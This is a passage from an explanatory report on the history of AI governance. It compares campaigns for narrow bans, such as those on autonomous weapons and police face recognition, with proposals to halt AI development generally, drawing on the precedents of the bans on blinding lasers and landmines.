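# Why bans on particular uses of AI were politically thinkable before 2023 when a general halt to AI was not

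## What was proposed before 2023, and what counts as politically thinkable?

Governments were considering bans on particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI) well before 2023. From 2013 diplomats at the United Nations discussed a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, and from 2019 several American cities banned their police from using face recognition. In those years almost no public body considered stopping AI development as a whole, though some well-known scientists had warned that advanced AI might endanger humanity. A general halt was not widely debated until March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems.

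Two open letters from 2015 show the difference, because many of the same people signed both. The earlier one is the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, issued it after a conference in Puerto Rico in early January. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that the systems do what people want them to do. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. They called the potential benefits huge and thought the end of disease and poverty might be within reach. They also described a virtuous cycle in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts more investment, which pays for more improvements. An advocate of a halt would call that cycle the problem.

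Some people who signed the 2015 open letter on AI research were already worried about the danger. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists among the first 70 or so names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent years arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Elon Musk signed too, and within days gave $10 million, which went into research grants. Other signers included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Any statement that all of them could sign was bound to be mild, so we shouldn't read too much into the absence of a call for a halt. The letter does show what a worried researcher could ask for in early 2015 while the heads of the leading laboratories signed the same text.

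By July the request had changed for one application, autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The letter's example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets.

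They argued for a ban mainly to prevent an arms race. They wrote that such weapons were feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare or costly materials, every significant power could soon mass-produce them cheaply. The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

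Many people signed both letters. The reprint of the July letter in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists twelve AI researchers first, and at least nine of them had also signed in January: Russell, LeCun, Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Henry Kautz, Demis Hassabis, Oren Etzioni, Peter Norvig and Geoffrey Hinton. So had Musk, Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to *Artificial intelligence research call*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against these weapons, the research agenda attached to the January letter already included the question of how to define "meaningful human control" over a weapon. In six months the same circle went from listing autonomous weapons as a topic to study to asking governments to ban them, but it made no comparable move on advanced AI.

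One passage in the July letter helps to explain why people who were building AI were comfortable with a ban. The signatories wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field by doing so", since that might set off a public backlash against AI and deprive society of its future benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. On this view, a narrow ban protects the field by prohibiting the application most likely to discredit it. Yoshua Bengio, another January signatory, made the same point two years later, when 116 roboticists and AI researchers wrote to the UN about the same weapons. He warned that weaponising AI could hurt the development of its good applications (Fortune, 2017).

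This argument can't be used to support a halt to all AI development, because a halt would itself cause the loss of benefits that the signatories feared. The wish to protect AI's reputation helps explain why researchers were willing to sign the July letter, but it can't explain why diplomats took up autonomous weapons, because they had done so two years earlier.

### Terms

In the rest of this report, *narrow restraint* means a ban or moratorium on one use or kind of AI that leaves the rest of the field alone. Its advocates were careful to limit its scope. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum written a few months after the July letter, assured diplomats that a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect self-driving cars or other civilian robotics. The ban would cover research only if the technology could be used only for such weapons, or if the researchers explicitly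 intended it for them.

A *general halt* is a stop, pause or deliberate slowing of AI development as a whole, or of all the most capable systems. Advocates of a general halt have often had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nobody had built AGI before 2023, so a halt aimed at it meant restricting current research because of a system that had only been forecast.

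A *moratorium* is a stop for a set time or until a stated condition is met, and it can be narrow or general. The model case is a narrow one from 2013, when Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended that all states declare national moratoria on at least the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework. He set no end date, and in practice a moratorium of this kind lasts as long as states disagree.

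*Relinquishment* goes further and means deciding not to develop a technology at all. The computer scientist Bill Joy gave the word this sense in an essay for Wired (2000), where he proposed holding back technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His leading example of success was the narrow American decision to give up biological weapons, but his proposal covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together.

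### A test of thinkability

"Unthinkable" is a loose word in politics. People use it for ideas that nobody has had, for ideas that nobody respectable will voice, and for ideas that a parliament has just voted down. Here a proposal counts as *politically thinkable* if established organisations put it forward and a body with power to act debated it on the record, whether or not that body adopted it. Five questions turn this into something that one can look up:

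1. Did the proposal have an established sponsor, such as a government, a UN official or a large campaign group?
2. Did an official body put it on its agenda?
3. Did anyone produce a draft text?
4. Did the body vote, or reach whatever kind of decision its rules provide for?
5. Did it adopt a binding rule?

A proposal is thinkable if the answers to the first two questions on the list are yes. The other three measure how far it then got, and a proposal can pass the first four and fail the last, as the European Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons did. *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems on the agenda of the Human Rights Council*, a University of Pretoria notice about Heyns's work, includes the resolution among the responses that followed his report. Such a resolution has sponsors, an agenda item, a text and a vote, but it is not binding on any army.

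The treaty talks are the larger example. They take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members add bans as protocols and decide by consensus, so a few states can block any ban. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that many of the 125 member states, including Austria and New Zealand, had called for a total ban by the review conference of December 2021. Experts had spent several meetings that year discussing what a protocol might contain. Russia and the United States rejected anything binding, and the conference agreed on ten more days of talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts much the same outcome at the next review conference in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States have officially debated a ban for thirteen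 years, so the idea is politically thinkable even though they cannot adopt it.

The test favors proposals that an existing institution could take up, which biases the comparison. A weapons ban could go to a forum that already had members, a calendar and a procedure for adding protocols, and a ban on police equipment could go to any city council. No treaty body or ministry was responsible for the development of AI in general. The results therefore partly reflect whether a suitable institution existed, not only a proposal's merits or popularity. The test also covers only public records. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), cautions that historians undercount technologies that governments considered and quietly dropped, because these leave few traces. A ministry might have considered a general halt in private before 2023, but nobody has produced evidence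 of it, and a secret discussion would not make a proposal politically thinkable in the sense used here.

### The proposals, 2000–2022

The table lists the main proposals, including those of Thomas Metzinger and Katja Grace, and how far each had got by the end of 2022. Metzinger is a German philosopher who wanted to stop research that might create machines capable of suffering. Grace, a researcher on AI risk who had signed the January 2015 letter, published an essay in December 2022 arguing that people should take the idea of slowing AI seriously.

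| Year | Proposal | Kind | Sponsor | Furthest step by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Relinquish the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | General (wider than AI) | Bill Joy | Magazine essay |
| 2012 | No autonomous weapons without special high-level approval | Narrow | US Department of Defense | Adopted as department policy |
| 2013 | National moratoria on lethal autonomous robotics | Narrow | Christof Heyns, UN special rapporteur | Debate in the Human Rights Council |
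| 2013 | Treaty ban on autonomous weapons | Narrow | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; later a group of states | Official talks in the CCW; no binding rule |
| 2019 | Ban on face recognition by city departments, San Francisco | Narrow | Aaron Peskin, city supervisor | Adopted as a city ordinance |
| 2021 | Moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering | Narrow | Thomas Metzinger | Journal article |
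| 2021 | EU list of prohibited AI practices | Narrow | European Commission | Draft law before Parliament and member states (adopted in 2024) |
| 2022 | A human in every decision to launch nuclear weapons | Narrow | US Department of Defense | Adopted as national policy |
| 2022 | Slow the development of advanced AI | General | Katja Grace | Online essay |

Both general proposals got no further than an essay by one person, and neither had even an established sponsor. Maas, a participant in the debate, wrote in August 2022 that proposals to contain advanced AI outright had "not previously received much attention", even among thinkers who considered it an existential risk. He attributed this largely to a belief that military and economic competition would defeat any such attempt, and that a developer who held back would only leave the field to someone less careful.

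The narrow proposals varied widely in how far they got. Heyns's reached an official debate within weeks. States discussed it on 30 May 2013, the first time they had discussed such weapons in any international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, a notice from the British campaign group Article 36. Three years later, 14 countries had called for a preventive ban, by the count in Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). Metzinger's moratorium was just as narrow but got no further than Joy's essay, so narrowness alone was not enough to get a proposal into politics. The adopted rules also differed in kind. The 2012 directive was an American department's own weapons policy, which the department can rewrite at any time. Heyns commended it and described it as a process of self-regulation that imposed "a form of moratorium". San Francisco's ban was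 law, but it applied to only one city.

The usual explanation of the pattern has four parts. A narrow ban concerns victims whom people can picture, such as a civilian whom a machine has mistaken for a soldier, or a man jailed because software confused his face with another's. Existing law already applied, with international humanitarian law (which limits how wars are fought and which weapons may be used) covering the first case and privacy and discrimination law the second. Earlier bans on particular weapons offered precedents. Finally, those who had to accept the ban gave up only one product or programme. On this account, general AI development had none of these features. Its feared harm was diffuse and speculative and would come at an unknown date from systems that nobody had built, and companies and states were relying on AI development for future growth. Maas made a brief version of this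 argument when he wrote that AI shares few of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. The explanation is plausible, but it was easy to assemble once the outcome was known. If it is right, narrow proposals that lacked these features should have failed, other technologies should show the same pattern, and general halts should have entered politics only when some of the features changed. Autonomous weapons already fit it poorly, because they had the imaginable victims, the law and the precedents, but there was still no treaty at the end of 2022. This suggests that the features that get a ban discussed may not be enough to get it adopted.

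## Why did the bans on blinding lasers and landmines become the models?

When campaigners began asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons, they could point to two successes from the 1990s. In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, the only ban they have added to the convention since its adoption in 1980. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The major military powers had agreed to the laser ban, but several of them stayed out of the landmine treaty. According to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017), ten organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Several were veterans of the landmine campaign, and Jody Williams, who had led that campaign, helped to lead the new one.

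### Blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. The same kind of beam can blind, as Peters (1996) explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons*. The eye focuses the light onto the retina, where it can do permanent damage in a fraction of a second, and binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. A range-finder and a blinding weapon can be physically similar, so a ban had to distinguish them by purpose.

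Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Government experts discussed them as "future weapons" at conferences in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. They had little information, and some thought such lasers were unlikely to appear soon. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argue that the "future weapons" label made lasers seem less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible harm. When states adopted the CCW in 1980, they attached rules on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons, but none on lasers. Laser weapons were closer than some experts had thought. By Peters's account, American manufacturers received their first contracts to develop them, for use on helicopters, in 1975 and 1976.

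Sweden tried again in 1986, with Switzerland, at an international conference of the Red Cross. Their draft resolution would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people, because blinding causes unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recounts that a few interested states opposed the text and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

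A ban also faced a legal objection. In 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer concluded, in an opinion the ICRC later reprinted as *United States, Memorandum of Law*, that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering. He thought blinding was more humane than the injuries caused by comparable weapons.

The ICRC responded to the indifference by collecting evidence. In June 1989 it brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to ask whether the weapons were coming and what they would do to people. Laser and eye specialists went through the technical details in mid-1990. Opponents of a ban were arguing that it is better to be blind than dead, so that November surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. According to figures that Peters cites, conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of those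 they injure, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. A blinded soldier would never return. The comparison weakened the opponents' argument, because many of those blinded would otherwise have had wounds that heal. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, acting in a personal capacity, joined some of the scientists for a last meeting. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade such weapons, but the great majority favoured a specific rule, preferably a new CCW protocol.

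Lasers got onto a negotiating agenda because of landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW in order to tighten the rules on mines. Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure for a clause that let delegates consider new protocols as well. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, 12 of the 13 states that spoke on lasers backed a ban. By January 1995 the ban had 25 supporters, and only the American delegation opposed any protocol on lasers. President Clinton wrote in February that negotiations on lasers risked diverting attention from landmines.

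In spring 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet that promised to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that these developments looked discouraging but helped, because ministries that had thought blinding lasers were a distant prospect stopped being indifferent. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes in May. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.

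Perry reversed the American position on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened. His department would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch wrote that September that the United States had been one of the major opponents of a ban. The military had awarded a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted laser the day before Perry's announcement, and the Pentagon cancelled that programme five weeks later. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding any. The position changed partly because Perry had found little support for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a deputy under-secretary, said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The laser ban is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears,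 because American officials gave up a weapon they had decided they could do without.

In Vienna the delegates set aside four half-days for lasers, and a small group of states largely settled the hardest wording on 3 October. Ten days later the conference adopted Protocol IV. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Delegates took the quoted wording from Perry's policy. The French delegation read "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, delegates therefore added that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The protocol also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone.

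The protocol does not ban most military lasers. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges and mark targets, and the ban does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of such use. British and American delegates insisted on this exemption because they feared war-crimes charges against soldiers who blinded someone by accident. Lasers that only dazzle remain legal, and American troops used them at Iraqi checkpoints in 2006. The protocol also exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment, even though a beam aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such an injury incidental. Ten states wanted to prohibit production too, but four objected that this would require verification, and the conference left production out.

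The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC announced that this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. That claim is slightly overstated, because the ban came before mass production but after the first injuries. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC counted among the first known victims an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who went blind after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his range-finder. The ban also came some twenty years after government experts had treated the subject as a matter for the future, when a sales leaflet for such a weapon was already available to delegates.

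### Landmines

Campaigners against landmines had to change minds about a weapon that armies had used for more than a century. The two sides in the American Civil War laid fewer than 20,000 mines between them, and nineteenth-century critics called mines barbarous and cowardly. Watts (2015) recounts in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* that by the Second World War armies were laying them by the hundred million. By then, most people had come to accept them as lawful. Officers valued mines mainly for slowing attackers or steering them into the line of fire, which let fewer defenders hold a long front. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines limited their use near civilians and required armies to record where they had laid them. These rules came largely from military doctrine, so professional armies had to change little to follow them.

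The case for banning landmines began with medical evidence. The ICRC and two human rights groups, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published field hospital data on the previously unknown number and spread of mine injuries. Campaigners added photographs and stories of amputees. They also pointed to the burden on farming, health services and survivors' families. Some of their claims were unsound. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the likeliest victims despite data to the contrary, and Watts reports that some studies drastically overestimated the number of mines in the ground. He does not doubt the casualties, which reliable estimates put at more than ten thousand a year.

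Campaigners also disputed the military value of anti-personnel mines. In a 1996 study called *Friend or Foe*, the ICRC questioned whether the mines were useful enough to justify the harm to the army that laid them, including casualties, lost flexibility and the hostility of local people. Horowitz and Macdonald think this may have mattered most. By the 1990s newer technology could do the same job, except possibly on the Korean border, so the major armies put up relatively weak opposition.

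Even so, the CCW could not agree on a landmine ban. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the 1995 review conference completed its work on lasers but not on mines. In two further sessions in 1996, delegates agreed only on tighter restrictions, which were more lenient for mines that deactivate themselves than for those that do not. Because every member had a veto, supporters of a ban had little hope of a stronger text.

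A group of governments and campaigners therefore left the forum. In 1996 Canada launched a separate negotiation, the Ottawa process, with rules that favoured a ban. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. Other participants attended as observers. The process took 14 months and produced a treaty that forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty had 162 members by 2015, though several European states have since withdrawn. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. The United States took part but tried to weaken the text, and it never joined. Even so, world stockpiles fell from about 100 million mines in the 1990s to about 50 million in 2017, according to Horowitz and Macdonald.

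Later campaigners could draw conflicting lessons from the two cases about where to negotiate. The laser ban suggested that patience inside the CCW could win over even a major opponent. The landmine treaty suggested that it was better to leave once talks stalled, even if the states that mattered most militarily did not join the resulting treaty.

### Grafting

In a 1998 study of the landmine campaign, the political scientist Richard Price described a technique he called *grafting*, which attaches a new prohibition to a norm people already accept. Advocates then have to persuade people only that a particular weapon violates the norm, not that the norm is right.

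According to Rosert and Sauer, who draw on Price, landmine campaigners based their case for a ban on the existing revulsion at weapons of mass destruction. They argued that mines also threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape their users' control. Governments that accepted that some weapons were unusable whatever their military value should therefore include mines among them. The campaigners also relied on the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a mine cannot do because it goes off under whoever steps on it.

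The ICRC had done something similar with lasers. Its legal argument rested on the ban on unnecessary suffering, which goes back to the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets. For a wider audience, it published an eight-page brochure in 1994, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of First World War soldiers blinded by gas. Even a reader who had never heard of laser weapons would already have objected to poison gas. Campaigners can also graft a new cause onto a recent ban. Those opposing cluster munitions later called the weapons de facto landmines, and won their own treaty in 2008.

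An opponent can accept the norm and still deny that the weapon violates it, as the US Army did in 1988. But grafting a ban onto an existing norm at least limits the argument to whether that norm covers a new case. This is one reason narrow restraint was easier to propose than a general halt. Before 2023 there was a long-accepted rule against attacking civilians but no comparable rule against building more capable software, so advocates of a general halt had to argue for the rule itself.

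### The 2015 memorandum

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for the laser ban itself, set out the precedent for CCW delegates in *Precedent for Preemption*. It drew five parallels between blinding lasers and fully autonomous weapons:

1. **Public conscience.** The Martens Clause, which treaties on the laws of war have contained since 1899, appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The European Parliament used this language against deliberate blinding in 1995. Human Rights Watch argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill offends the same principles.
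2. **Danger to civilians.** Some states had warned that lasers would harm civilians as well as soldiers. An autonomous weapon might fail to tell a civilian from a fighter, or to judge whether the harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain.
3. **Proliferation.** The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The AI researchers who signed the July 2015 open letter made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons.
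4. **Unclear law.** In 1995 states disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding lasers, but agreed that a specific rule would settle the matter. Sweden thought the lasers illegal and still wanted a treaty, in order to remove other states' doubts.
5. **Legitimate technology.** Critics of both bans feared that they would hold back useful technology, and Human Rights Watch replied that the laser ban had done nothing of the kind.

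The assurance about legitimate technology matters most for the comparison with a general halt. In 1995 Japan, the European Union and the United States supported a protocol on the understanding that it would not affect other military uses of lasers. Sweden, the ban's longest-standing advocate, said it did not intend to deny anyone laser technology. Twenty years later armies were still guiding weapons with lasers, and surgeons were routinely using them to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch therefore had a precedent for its promise that a ban would not harm civilian robotics. Nobody could give that assurance about a general halt to AI, because it would stop legitimate technology too.

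The parallel about civilians is weaker. Rosert and Sauer describe the laser ban as the only contemporary weapons ban based on the principle of unnecessary suffering, which means its purpose was to protect soldiers. The 1995 conference was mainly about landmines, and at least one statement Human Rights Watch cites, from Mexico, concerned mines and lasers together.

Human Rights Watch admitted that blinding lasers differ from fully autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers are one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas fully autonomous weapons are a broad class and might transform it. Human Rights Watch concluded that this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more pressing. That may be a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make one more likely, because armies will want to keep a weapon that could transform warfare.

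### Crootof's twelve conditions

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made much the same objection that month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She agreed that the laser ban was by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. No party had broken it and no state had used such a laser in war. But she thought it had succeeded because of features that autonomous weapons lack. States gave up little by accepting it, since a laser that dazzles temporarily can often do the same job. They even kept the right to use lasers that kill, a distinction she called "morally bizarre" but explicable. She still supported Human Rights Watch's call for a formal group of experts in the CCW, and thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them.

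To make the comparison, Crootof merged eight traits of successful bans from her own historical survey with seven factors from a similar study by Watts, producing twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. In her survey, published in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she explains that most failed bans targeted weapons that worked extremely well and did something no other weapon could. Clear wording also helps, because governments want to know exactly what they are giving up and because others can then spot a violation. She suggests that a 1907 declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons might have won more ratifications if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar nature".

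The table applies Crootof's list of conditions to all three weapons. She discussed lasers and autonomous weapons in general terms and did not score landmines. The table uses her judgements where she gives them and otherwise relies on the histories by Doswald-Beck, Peters, Watts, Rosert and Sauer, and Horowitz and Macdonald. "Yes" means the condition favours a ban.

| Condition | Blinding lasers (1995) | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Autonomous weapons (2015) |
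|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly: officers saw little need for it | Disputed | No |
| Other means can achieve a similar aim | Yes | Mostly, except perhaps in Korea | No, where speed is decisive |
| The weapon is not novel, and its effects are clear | Partly: new device, familiar injury | Yes | No |
| Earlier rules cover it or a similar weapon | No, only general principles | Yes, since 1980 | No |
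| Social or military disruption is unlikely | Yes | Militarily yes, socially no | No |
| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | Yes | No | No, on Crootof's definition |
| It causes superfluous injury | Yes, though the US Army had denied it | Yes, campaigners argued | No: the injury depends on the munition |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | Largely yes | No, but disputed |
| It is notorious enough to mobilise the public | Yes, to a modest degree | Yes | Yes |
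| States are sufficiently committed | Yes, once the US changed sides | Partly: major powers stayed out | No |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Violations are identifiable | Partly: purpose can be hard to prove | Mostly | No |

Autonomous weapons clearly meet one of the twelve conditions, as Crootof also found. Several of the scores depend on how one defines an autonomous weapon. Crootof included systems already in service, such as defences that must react faster than a person can, so she judged that armies had integrated the weapon and found it uniquely effective. Human Rights Watch meant machines that did not yet exist. By that definition, no army has integrated the weapon and nobody knows how effective it will be.

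That uncertainty may not help a ban much. Horowitz and Macdonald argue that states are wary of giving up something that could prove useful later. Watts reached a similar view in a follow-up article, *Autonomous weapons* (2016). He found that some of the weapons' features favour regulation and others work against it. This is more encouraging for a ban than Crootof's count, but he still thought a meaningful ban unlikely in the near future, mainly because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain. The two sides also disagree about whether the weapons are indiscriminate. Crootof pointed out that armies can use existing systems discriminately, while Human Rights Watch doubted that future ones could cope with fighters who blend into a civilian population.

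The list has other problems as a forecast. State commitment comes close to restating the outcome it should help predict. The conditions also overlap. A weapon that is hard to define will usually be hard to monitor, so failing both conditions counts against a ban less than it seems to. Scores also change over time. In 1986 almost no states were committed to banning blinding lasers, the weapons had little notoriety, and American military studies from the early 1980s had called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers". Anyone scoring them then would have predicted that a ban would fail, but one was adopted in 1995. Crootof herself notes that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is among the more effective ones.

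More importantly, Crootof's conditions are for a *successful* ban. A weapon can fail nearly all of them and a ban on it can still be politically thinkable, as it was for autonomous weapons. General AI development would have met about as few, since it was useful, novel, hard to define and without an obvious substitute. The conditions therefore can't explain why governments discussed banning autonomous weapons but not halting AI. The campaign against autonomous weapons had advantages not on Crootof's list, above all a forum that had already banned one unfinished weapon and organisers who had won such bans before.

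## Why could governments discuss a ban on autonomous weapons?

Governments could discuss autonomous weapons partly because they had already accepted laws that such weapons might break. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a study that applied those laws to machines that did not yet exist. Some military and robotics experts were then predicting fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. A diplomat could doubt that forecast and still have a view on Human Rights Watch's question of whether a machine could follow rules written for soldiers.

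### The law that already applied

The most important rule was *distinction*, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and never deliberately target civilians. It also outlaws indiscriminate weapons, such as those that attackers cannot aim at a specific military target. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine would fail to make this distinction in wars where fighters wear no uniform, because a soldier then has to judge what people intend. It gave the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would understand the scene, but a machine might detect only someone running towards it and two others carrying weapons.

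*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. The law has no formula for this comparison, and lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Human Rights Watch argued that programmers could not foresee every situation, and that a machine could not exercise the judgement needed in the ones they missed.

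The ban on *unnecessary suffering*, on which the laser ban rested, forbids weapons that injure soldiers more severely than the military purpose requires. It is hard to use against autonomy, because a rifle makes the same wound whether a person or a computer fires it. Human Rights Watch came closest to doing so when it argued from military necessity that a robot sentry, after shooting an intruder, may be unable to tell whether he is badly wounded, slightly hurt or pretending, and so may shoot him again for no reason. But that argument concerns how an army uses the weapon, not the injury the weapon is built to cause.

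Campaigners also relied on a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty starts while a state is still studying or developing the weapon. Human Rights Watch thought a fully autonomous weapon would fail an honest review, and urged governments to begin reviewing the relevant components at the start of development. The provision also weakened the objection that it was too early to discuss autonomous weapons, since most governments had already promised to consider the legality of weapons they had not finished building.

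The Martens Clause appeals to humanity and the public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that people disagreed about machines that kill without supervision, but said that many found the idea shocking and that states should take this into account. Later polls gave the claim some support. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, cite a 2013 poll in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons and a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. A survey experiment by Michael Horowitz suggests that this opposition depends on what people hear about the weapons' military value. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps them to interpret other rules.

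Human Rights Watch made two further arguments that did not depend on any one rule. The first was that machines lack the pity that may lead a soldier to refuse to fire on a crowd. The second was that a court might be unable to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine, which would weaken the law as a deterrent. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, the programmer and the manufacturer may not have intended it, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

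Lawyers could discuss these arguments at length, but the arguments did not prove that autonomous weapons were illegal. The strongest legal claims, those about distinction and proportionality, were predictions about what software would be unable to do.

### What the CCW supplied

The CCW gave governments a place to hold this argument. The Human Rights Council debated the subject in May 2013, and it came up later that year in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In November, only a year after *Losing Humanity* was published, 117 members of the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts.

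The convention already had delegates, annual sessions and allotted meeting days, and it regularly invited outside specialists, so nobody had to create anything for that meeting. Campaigners could make statements and hold side events, and they used this access to teach diplomats about a technology most of them did not know. By May 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Rosert and Sauer report that delegates, especially those from poorer countries, regularly acknowledged its influence on the talks.

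The CCW also provided a model for a ban. It already had five protocols on particular weapons, so advocates could ask for a sixth. Delegates knew roughly what a protocol looked like, what it might prohibit and how a state would join it, even if they had no clear idea of what an autonomous weapon was.

Governments could discuss a ban on autonomous weapons without committing to one. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a government that opposed a treaty could let experts discuss one, knowing it could block the result. The veto that later prevented a treaty probably made it easier to put the subject on the agenda. Opponents would have had more reason to keep autonomous weapons out of a forum that decided by majority.

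The experts met on correspondingly modest terms. Their meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 were informal. The members then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017, but they asked it only to discuss the issue and report back, not to prepare negotiations. The group had two weeks a year at first, which the members cut to seven days in 2019. That November they gave it the slightly more purposeful task of considering "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for such weapons. Frustrated campaigners said the process was slow and lacked ambition.

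### Why the fit was poor

Rosert and Sauer support binding rules on autonomous weapons, but in 2020 they concluded that the campaign for a ban had copied the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers too closely. They thought the earlier model suited autonomous weapons poorly in several ways.

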